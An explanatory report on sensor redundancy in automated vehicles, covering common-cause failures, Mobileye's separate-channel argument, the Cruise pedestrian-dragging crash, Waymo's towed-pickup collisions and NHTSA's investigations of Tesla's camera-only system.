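When a driver approaches a stationary car 1.8 metres wide at 50 km/h, the angle it fills in the driver's view doesn't grow at Engström and colleagues' mark of 0.05 radians a second until the car is about 22 metres away, or 1.6 seconds from impact. At 100 metres, the angle grows 20 times more slowly. Drivers also use other cues, such as brake lights, and usually begin to slow down much earlier. Radar can measure the closing speed directly at 100 metres, but this helps only if the software uses the measurement properly, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe.

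### Does human eyesight show that cameras are enough?

Human drivers use more than sight. They hear sirens, feel the car brake and turn, and interpret what they see using years of experience with roads and people. Supporters of camera-only driving often argue that cameras should be enough for a car because people drive with their eyes. Human driving does show that light carries enough information for ordinary driving most of the time, but in a camera-only car, software has to replace the driver's other senses and experience.

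The argument also relies on human perception being a good enough standard. Eleven of the Nottingham drivers looked straight at a motorcycle and still could not report it, and people are poor at judging the distance and speed of faraway objects. Cameras on all sides would remove some human weaknesses, such as having to look one way at a time, but would keep others, such as glare and the need to infer distance. Human drivers therefore show that driving mainly by sight is possible, but not that a particular set of cameras and software can do it at least as safely as a person.

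## Redundant channels and the failures they share

An automated vehicle can carry spare sensors, computers and brakes so that it can still stop safely if one fails. How much this redundancy improves safety depends mainly on how often a spare fails at the same time as the part it backs up.

### Complementary sensors and redundant channels

Two sensors are complementary if the software needs both, and redundant if it can work with either one alone. BEVFusion with ordinary training detected almost nothing without lidar, so its cameras could not serve as a backup. Redundancy requires channels, which are chains of sensors and software that can each do the task alone.

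Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver assistance systems to many carmakers, has based its automated driving system on this distinction. One channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two test fleets, one without radar or lidar and one without cameras.

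A complete model of the surroundings is hard to build without cameras. Radar and lidar cannot tell a red light from a green one, so a channel that relies on them needs another source for the state of traffic lights, such as a radio broadcast from the signal itself. Without that source, the camera channel has no backup for reading traffic lights, even if the radar and lidar channel is good at detecting pedestrians.

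### What voting can do

Suppose two channels make independent errors, and each misses 1% of real obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of cases where the road is clear. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses only the 0.01% of obstacles that both channels miss, but it brakes unnecessarily in about 2% of clear-road cases. If it brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, it misses about 2% of obstacles and brakes unnecessarily in 0.01% of clear-road cases.

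| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two channels | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any of three channels | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| At least two of three channels | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Comparing two channels can reveal a disagreement but not which channel is wrong. That is enough if the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals around Gothenburg. If their results differ, the signals turn red and the trains wait. A car on a motorway has no equally safe response, since braking for every disagreement would cause rear-end collisions.

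*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) argues that unnecessary braking is uncomfortable but won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. The paper also notes that human drivers often follow too closely, which weakens this argument.

A third channel allows a majority vote, which reduces both kinds of error. Voting works best for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake. But if a van is blocking the lane, one channel might plan to pass it on the left, another to pass it on the right, and the third to wait. There is then no majority, and averaging the first two plans would steer the car into the van.

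According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025), Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said in January 2025 that braking whenever any of three sensors triggers it roughly triples unnecessary braking, and that voting does not cover decisions with more than two options. Mobileye instead uses a primary system that proposes a plan, a guardian that checks whether the plan is acceptable, and a fallback system that supplies another plan if the guardian rejects the first. The car does the wrong thing only if at least two of the three fail. For example, if the primary plan is bad, the car follows a bad plan only if the guardian wrongly accepts it or the fallback plan is also bad. With independent 1% error rates, at least two systems fail 0.03% of the time, the same rate as with a majority vote, but this design does not require averaging two plans.

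### The case for testing each channel separately

Mobileye also argues that separate channels need far less testing. Weast, who wrote the paper at Intel when it owned Mobileye, estimates that human drivers have about one injury crash per 50,000 hours. A system that went a million hours between crashes would be 20 times better, but a fleet of a million such cars would still have a crash every hour. Weast therefore sets a goal of 10 million hours between sensing failures that could lead to a crash.

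If failures occur at random, proving such a figure with 95% confidence takes about three times the target in driving hours without a failure, so this goal would require 30 million hours. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's original version of the argument, put the requirement at more than a billion hours, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. In principle, a software update could mean starting the test again.

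Two independent channels would avoid the problem. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. The company then has to prove only the 10,000-hour figure for each channel, which takes about 30,000 hours without a failure. Weast says a fleet of 100 cars could do this in a few months. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that the data needed falls from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

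The calculation counts two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. This overstates the risk of overlap for a missed detection that lasts half a second and understates it for a lens that stays dirty all day. The assumption that the channels fail independently matters much more. Shashua has compared the two channels to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. Their software probably won't crash together, but a shared cause, such as being dropped in water, can disable both phones.

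### How a few shared failures change the result

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that makes several supposedly separate channels fail together. Heavy snow can do this to cameras and lidar, and so can an error in a map that both channels use. If each channel fails with probability p per hour, and a share β of those failures have a common cause, the probability that both fail is roughly:

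P(both fail) ≈ βp + p²

If each of two channels has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and their failures have no common causes, both fail together once per 100 million hours. If 1% of failures have a common cause, joint failures happen about once in a million hours, and common causes account for 99% of them. Making the independent failures ten times rarer would then reduce joint failures by only about 1%, and a third channel would not help if the same causes affected it too.

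A million hours is still 100 times better than either channel alone, so the redundancy is worth having, but it is only a tenth of Weast's goal of 10 million hours. To reach that goal, the common-cause share must be below about 0.09%, or fewer than one failure in 1,000.

Mobileye's 2017 paper recognises that perfect independence is unlikely and requires only approximate independence, meaning that the probability of a joint failure is at most c times the product of the separate probabilities. The argument still holds if c is 2 or 5, but c is about 100 if 1% of failures have a common cause.

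The tests that Mobileye proposes are too short to measure c. Suppose both channels run together for 30,000 hours. If they fail together once in a million hours, there is a 97% chance of seeing no joint failure during the test. If they fail together once in 100 million hours, the chance is 99.97%. The company would therefore learn almost nothing about which rate is right from a test without a joint failure.

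In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) reach the same conclusion more formally. They derive the formula above with the correlation between the channels' failures in place of β, then calculate that proving this correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish the independence of separately written programs at very high levels of reliability.

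The case for two channels has to rest partly on engineering arguments, such as sensors that rely on different physics, separate training data, and a deliberate search for shared causes of failure. These arguments can be good, and tens of thousands of hours of driving do not replace them.

### Testing independence on ordinary misses

Failures that would cause a crash are too rare to study easily, but ordinary missed detections are common and can be used to test whether two detectors fail independently. Cao and colleagues ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same scenes from the nuScenes validation data. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the labelled objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 21.3% of the objects (0.536 × 0.398), but both missed 31.2%.

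The lidar detector missed 58% of the objects the camera detector missed, but only 19% of those the camera detector found. The ratio of observed to predicted joint misses, which corresponds to c, is about 1.5.

This is partly because the total mixes easy and hard objects. Suppose each detector misses 10% of easy objects and 90% of hard ones, that each kind makes up half of all objects, and that the misses are independent within each half. Each detector then misses 50% of all objects, so if the misses were also independent overall, both detectors would miss 25% of objects. But both miss 1% of the easy objects and 81% of the hard ones, which is 41% of all objects, even though neither detector influences the other.

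Distance is one obvious source of difficulty, and the test can be repeated within each distance band.

| Distance | Joint misses predicted by independence | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The observed share is higher in every band. Weighting the bands by their approximate number of objects raises the overall prediction from 21.3% to about 24%, so distance explains only about a quarter of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from other conditions that make detection harder for both sensors. A pedestrian behind a parked van is hidden from both at any distance, and a small object gives both little data.

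The extra joint misses matter even if they are a statistical effect of pooling easy and hard objects. A car on a real street meets both, and it can hit the pedestrian behind the van whatever the reason for the two misses. If difficulty is the shared cause, one remedy is for the car to slow down where it expects hard objects, such as beside a row of parked vans.

The ratio is also highest close to the car, at 1.8, and lowest beyond 50 metres, at 1.2. The ratio cannot rise much when both detectors miss most objects. For failures as rare as one in 10,000 hours, it could be far higher than 1.8.

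These figures show that two detectors are not necessarily independent just because they rely on different physics. They do not refute Mobileye's claim, however, because they come from research detectors and many of the missed objects probably posed no danger. Mobileye counts a perception error only if it would inevitably lead to a crash, and missing a parked car in a single frame would not.

### Separate teams can make the same mistake

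Software engineers tested the same assumption long before automated cars. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the computer takes the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference version.

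Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. More than one program failed in 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together in two of the 1,255 cases. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

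Students who had never met made the same errors because the same parts of the problem were hard for all of them. For instance, four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. This is the same effect as with the easy and hard objects, except that here the difficulty affected the programmers.

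The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, but that their result did not show it to be useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have made them easy to write. Versions written by one model could easily share the same faults.

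Neural networks can also share errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks to recognise handwritten letters. When the two networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71, and giving them different architectures made no difference. Separate training data reduced it to 0.58. The researchers also trained networks to avoid each other's errors, but pushing the correlation below 0.3 cut the average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

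Different views of the same object helped much more. When five networks were each shown a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.24. That supports Mobileye's decision to separate the channels by sensor. But if two driving channels that each average 10,000 hours between failures had a correlation of 0.24, they would fail together about once in 42,000 hours, only about a quarter as often as one channel alone. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for cameras and radar, which differ far more than two views of a digit, and errors in a toy problem may be a poor guide to rare failures on the road.

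Two channels in a car can share sources of error other than the weather. The same company usually writes the requirements for both, and the same annotators may have labelled the training data. Mobileye also checks the output of both channels against one set of driving rules, which includes assumptions about how hard other cars will brake. If the car ahead brakes harder than the rules assume, the car can be following too closely whichever channel it relies on.

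### Spare computers, power, brakes and steering

A channel that detects a pedestrian is no use if the car cannot brake. If power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still steer and brake by applying more force. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so it needs a second way to brake and steer, with its own computer and power supply.

Redundancy generally works better for hardware than for software. Hardware parts often wear out at random, and engineers can trace what two parts have in common, such as two computers fed by the same battery, two cables through the same connector, or a short circuit in one power supply that drains the other. Engineers can still miss a shared weakness, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

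Two identical computers protect the car against a broken chip but not against a bug, because the same software will give the same wrong answer on both. Some designs therefore pair a complex main system with a much simpler one that only has to keep the car in its lane and stop it. The simpler system's software is easier to check, and it is less likely to repeat the main system's errors if different people write it and it does not use the main system's list of detected objects.

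A backup can also fail unnoticed, because the car doesn't use it in normal driving. Suppose the main brakes and the backup each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the car tests the backup only every 1,000 hours, the backup has on average a 0.5% chance of being already broken when the main brakes fail, and the car loses both about once in 20 million hours. If the car instead runs a short self-test each day, say every 10 hours of driving, it loses both about once in 2 billion hours, which is 100 times less often and requires no new hardware.

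More parts also mean more faults. A car with two braking systems will need brake repairs about twice as often, so redundancy makes it safer but less often available.

### Choosing a fallback

When something important fails, the car has to choose a fallback, such as stopping in its lane, pulling over, or driving slowly to a safer place. Engineers call the end state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this name overstates how safe the state is, because the standard term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and other states may be safer.

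The best response to a failure depends on what still works. Shashua says that if one of Mobileye's channels fails, the car can continue safely on the other, while a car that fuses all its sensors early has to stop at once. That is an advantage, since stopping in a fast lane or a tunnel is dangerous. But the remaining channel no longer has a backup. If it fails once per 10,000 hours, the chance of it failing is about one in 600,000 during a one-minute drive to a lay-by, and one in 1,000 during a ten-hour shift. The car should therefore use the remaining channel only to get off the road.

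The fallback also depends on the car correctly assessing its situation. A computer that stops responding is fairly easy to detect, but a computer can also keep running while being completely wrong about what has just happened.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Koopman assembled this sequence from the investigation reports.

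| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The paths that the software predicts for the Nissan and the pedestrian could collide, but it does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.8 | She enters its lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | It commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
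| 1.78 | It stops on top of her |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman notes that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

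The car pulled over because it misdiagnosed the collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between staying still and pulling over based on the type of collision, including its location and apparent severity. The software inferred this from its tracking of the pedestrian just before impact, but at that range the car's own body largely hid her from the lidar. It therefore mistook a frontal collision for a side impact, after which clearing the road would often be sensible. The car also misjudged its position and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

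The investigators found no broken hardware or software malfunction. The car had several sensors, and a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Another camera or lidar would have helped little, because the fallback relied on the same faulty picture of the scene as the normal driving software.

A much simpler check finally stopped the car. It detected that a wheel was turning faster than the car's movement could explain, but did not detect a person. Without it, the car might have dragged the woman up to 30 metres. The check worked because it relied on different evidence than the object tracker did, and a fallback needs that kind of independence. A better design would also have used this check, along with a pedestrian's recent track and the jolt of the impact, before allowing the car to move.

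The car waited only a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving off. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see the woman on the bonnet in the video, but by then the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian would have prevented the dragging. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, a short wait does very little harm. A car should wait whenever it might have hit a person, because this car did not detect that it had.

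Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its systems and said the update would have kept the car stationary. California had already suspended the company's driverless permit. An investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator found that its staff did not point out the dragging when they briefed officials the day after the collision, and instead relied on a video that some officials probably couldn't see properly because of poor internet connections.

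### Two cars and one towed truck

Cars in a fleet do not provide redundancy for one another if they all run the same software. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes how, on 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out of the centre turn lane into the lane beside it. A Waymo car in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

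Waymo traced both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, which occurred because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. Vehicles normally travel the way they point, but the pickup did not. If software assumes that a vehicle moving along the road at 10 metres a second, but angled 20 degrees to it, will travel the way it points, the predicted position will be off by about 3.4 metres sideways after one second. That is enough to make a blocked lane look clear. More sensors would have measured the pickup's position more precisely but would not have corrected that assumption.

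The company began updating its software nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. In February it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2024). The update dealt with this type of towed vehicle, but two other safeguards could help in other unusual cases. A simple collision check could project the pickup's measured movement over the next second or two, regardless of which way it faces, and brake the car if their paths meet. The first car could also have alerted the rest of the fleet in the few minutes before the second collision, and even a crude warning to keep away from a tow truck on that road might have prevented it.

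## Driving with cameras alone

When a car relies on cameras alone, anything that blinds them affects all of its driving software at once. Tesla accepts that risk. In May 2021 it announced that it would remove radar from the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in the United States. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* called the choice controversial for its lack of redundancy. Electrek reported that Tesla's engineers tried to persuade Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, to keep radar, but that he overruled them.

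### Tesla's case

In August 2025 Musk wrote that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Such conflicts do occur. A radar beam that is 2 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres is 6 metres wide at 150 metres, so an echo from a bridge over the road can look like one from a stopped lorry. Software that brakes for every such echo will sometimes brake needlessly, but filtering the echoes out may cause it to miss a real lorry. Adding sensors can also reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that, in simulated snow, a detector combining cameras with lidar was less accurate than one using lidar alone.

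Tesla also argues that a car needs excellent vision whatever other sensors it has. At a company event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy pointed out that people design signs and traffic lights for human eyes. Miller recounts that he told the audience they had driven there without "shooting lasers" out of their eyes. In his view, lidar is a crutch that gives a false sense of progress because it lets engineers postpone the harder problem of understanding images.

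Using a single sensor type also lets a company put all its effort into one model. EVKX's *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing* notes that one perception system can learn from a large fleet's video, and that using fewer sensor types reduces the work of calibration and fusion. Calibration matters because misalignment between camera and lidar can harm a fused detector more than losing the cameras.

Finally, cheaper hardware lets a company collect data from more cars. According to Miller, a Waymo car in 2019 may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Tesla had collected over a billion miles of data from cars with Autopilot, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Tesla's engineers looked for situations that the software handled badly, gathered similar examples from customers' cars, retrained the network and sent the updated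 network to the fleet.

History partly supports Tesla's camera-only approach. In 1995 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns demonstrated a camera-guided Mercedes that drove itself for 95% of a 1,600 km journey. Miller identifies computing power as the car's main limitation, and computers and neural networks have improved greatly since then. But the car also needed several video frames to work out distances, which made it dangerous when another car suddenly cut in.

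### The reply from companies that use lidar and radar

Waymo, Baidu, Zoox and Pony.ai all combine several types of sensor, partly so that one can cover for another that is blocked or broken, according to Contrary Research. When sensors disagree, their engineers answer Musk's question about which to trust by favoring the one whose reading better fits its known error margin, the recent history and the other evidence. If the software still cannot resolve the conflict, that is a reason to slow down.

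Removing the radar prevents disagreements between radar and camera, but it doesn't correct the camera's errors. If the distance estimated from camera images to a stopped lorry is 20 metres too long, a radar reading can expose the error. Without radar, the software has only one plausible distance and may have no sign that it is wrong.

Musk was also wrong to cite contention as the reason Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways". Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo has since run a driverless freeway service.

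Software can partly cross-check cameras by comparing the distance it calculates from two views with the distance it calculates from the car's motion. But the accuracy of both methods depends on lighting and visible texture, as EVKX notes. If the sun is low ahead, every forward camera faces it, and the side and rear cameras cannot show what is in front.

Lidar cannot detect the color of a traffic light hidden by glare. Miller therefore overstates its benefit in writing that a car with lidar can keep its speed in glare, while a camera-only car should slow down as a human would. Dust can also obscure lidar. The Stanford University car that won a 2005 desert race had cameras, lasers and radar, and the radar could still detect metal obstacles when dust obscured the other sensors.

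### How a camera system judges its own view

The simplest form of degradation detection checks the camera image itself for signs of trouble. Too many pixels at maximum brightness suggest glare, and blurred edges suggest dirt or water on the lens. Fog reduces contrast in a predictable way:

C = C₀ × e^(−3d/V)

Here C₀ is an object's contrast with its background close up, C is its contrast at distance d, and V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. If the visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast. Software can estimate V from how quickly the lane markings fade with distance.

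A company can also train a neural network on images that people have labelled as foggy, dusty or full of glare. The network produces a confidence value, and the car responds when the value passes a threshold. Tesla seems to do something like this. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the training data, error counts and thresholds of two features called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

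Such failsafe software depends on the same images as the driving software, so both can fail for the same reason. If fog or dust completely hides a car, the camera captures no trace of it, and the image may look much like an empty road on a pale day. The detector then finds no car, and the failsafe may find nothing unusual.

Glare can be hard to detect when it covers only a small area. If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres away appears 36 pixels wide in the image. A bright patch large enough to hide the car could cover about a thousandth of a million-pixel image, so the average brightness of the whole image would barely change. The software therefore has to check the part of the image that matters most, usually the road straight ahead.

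Radar would provide a check independent of the cameras. If it tracks a vehicle at 50 metres and the camera repeatedly fails to detect one there, the camera's view may be impaired. A map can provide a weaker check. If the fleet normally detects a certain sign from 120 metres and a car first detects it at 40 metres, visibility is probably poor. This works only where there is a sign. Musk has called high-definition maps "a mistake", though Tesla uses map data.

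The threshold must balance misses against false alarms, and the warning must also come early enough. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 111 metres to stop, so the driver needs the alert at least four seconds before the expected impact to avoid a stationary car.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's degradation detection in October 2024, after four crashes in which Full Self-Driving was engaged. It closed the first stage of the investigation, PE24031, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

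In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Using the same cameras to detect obstacles and to recognize impaired visibility makes it likely that both will fail together.

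Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, but an earlier alert does not guarantee that the driver would have braked in time.

In April 2025 Tesla described another remedy, "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail lost in processing, but not detail from a pixel already at its limit or from a car whose light the fog has scattered. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it did not know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it.

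Nine crashes is a small number for a system that owners have used for more than 6.5 billion miles, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's collection of safety evidence for European regulators. But NHTSA believes it may have missed some, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. Those limits also weaken Tesla's argument from data, because a huge fleet helps with rare conditions only if the company can find the relevant recordings.

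Tesla's broader figures do not show how well the system handles poor visibility either. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with Full Self-Driving than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road, but acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather or lighting. If the system crashed half as often as manual drivers in clear conditions but five times as often in glare and fog, and glare and fog made up 1% of the miles, its overall crash rate would still be about 45% lower. Drivers may also switch the system off when visibility is poor. Those who leave it on are still supervising it, so the figures measure the car and the driver together.

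### The request for "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", including emails, meeting notes and test records. Tesla had submitted the document during the first stage. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. The document does not seem to be public. Its title suggests that somebody at Tesla had described cases in which radar helped, but it does not show how many cases there were or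 whether later camera software solved them.

Other requests in the letter could produce stronger evidence. NHTSA asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, how long it takes to recognise the others, and how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. The agency also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A quieter alert might annoy drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen could miss it.

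NHTSA also asked Tesla to say whether 15 public statements are accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla's manual lists all three among the system's limitations.

In its letter, NHTSA requested mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility. The agency can judge whether the warnings work without that breakdown. To judge whether the system is more dangerous than a human driver, it would need some estimate of how far the cars drive in fog and glare, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions.

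Tesla had until 12 August to answer. As of early December 2026, the July letter seems to be the latest public filing, with no recall or decision to close the case.

### Phantom braking

The best evidence in Tesla's favour comes from an investigation into the opposite error, "phantom braking", in which a car slows down for an obstacle that isn't there. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry (PE22002) into about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

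NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, or one for every 27 cars. Drivers typically described slowing by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny days with shadows across the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency identified no collisions and concluded that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause one.

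Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and complaints about phantom braking began to rise that November. If conflicts with radar had been the main cause, complaints should have fallen. The rise counts against Musk's claim, though not decisively, because Tesla changed the software at the same time and news coverage also encouraged people to complain.

Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, probably because the first camera-only software was immature and Tesla largely fixed its false alarms without restoring radar. Some owners had probably sold their cars or grown used to the braking, but that is unlikely to explain such a steep fall.

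Software can brake less often just by ignoring weaker evidence, so fewer false alarms do not necessarily make a car safer. NHTSA is examining this possibility in its visibility investigation, and has asked Tesla which changes since April 2023 reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether they also caused more missed hazards.

Closing the inquiry also leaves other stops unexplained. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in the United States in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so nobody outside the company and the regulators can tell whether phantom braking played a part. NHTSA says that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no defect exists.

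### The Cybercab

In both investigations, a human driver could step in. The Cybercab lacks that protection because it has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit, opened the same day, of how Tesla had certified the car. One question is how far the certification relied on Tesla's decision that certain federal safety standards do not apply. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes this as a bet that Tesla's reading of the rules will survive scrutiny, or that the government will change them first.

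With no driver to alert, a Cybercab should drive no faster than it can stop within the distance it can see. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, its speed v in metres per second must satisfy:

0.5v + v²/8 ≤ visible distance

With 40 metres of visibility, the limit is 16 metres per second, or 58 km/h. If the software estimates the visibility at 80 metres instead, it will allow 84 km/h. If a stopped car then comes into view at 40 metres, the Cybercab cannot brake in time and will hit it at about 64 km/h. The engineering analysis covers only the supervised system, so it will not directly show how well the Cybercab estimates visibility.

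By mid-November, Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes to NHTSA. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, none travelling faster than 5 mph, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026). The other four cars had a test driver aboard and driver assistance engaged, and one hit another car at 53 mph. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, lists a pothole, a collision in a car park and a rear-end collision among the incidents. In another, a Cybercab crossed a pavement at 3 mph and drove off the kerb. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that both crashes with injuries involved cars with a test driver aboard.

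These crashes are weak evidence for either side. A car hit from behind by another driver has not necessarily made a mistake. Most of the 17 earlier Robotaxi crashes that Tesla detailed were not the system's fault, though a few were worrying, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The published accounts of the Cybercab crashes do not mention fog or glare, and they omit the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Darkness may soon be a harder test. Loynds reports that the Austin service used to stop at 11 p.m., but that Tesla now offers Robotaxi rides around the clock.

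### Two programs behind the same cameras

A company that uses only cameras could still run two separately developed driving programs and brake if either one detected an obstacle. This provides redundancy against a bug in one program, and overlapping cameras provide redundancy against a broken camera. Neither helps when glare or fog hides the obstacle from every camera.

Suppose two programs using the same cameras each fail to detect an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and 20% of those failures happen because the obstacle is not visible in the images. Both programs will then fail together about once in 50,000 hours, even if their other errors are independent. That is one-fifth the failure rate of a single program, but adding a third program using the same cameras would reduce it very little. The programs are also likely to share other errors, as Gottschalk and colleagues' networks did even with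 separate training data.

The two programs share the same cameras, so they are not separate channels. Better camera hardware can make these shared failures less common. A second camera with a much shorter exposure might capture detail in bright sun that the first one loses, and washers can clear dirt from a lens. In dense fog or dust, the car needs either a sensor that works at a different wavelength, such as radar, or a speed low enough to be safe with the little its cameras can still see.

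## How safety is tested and argued

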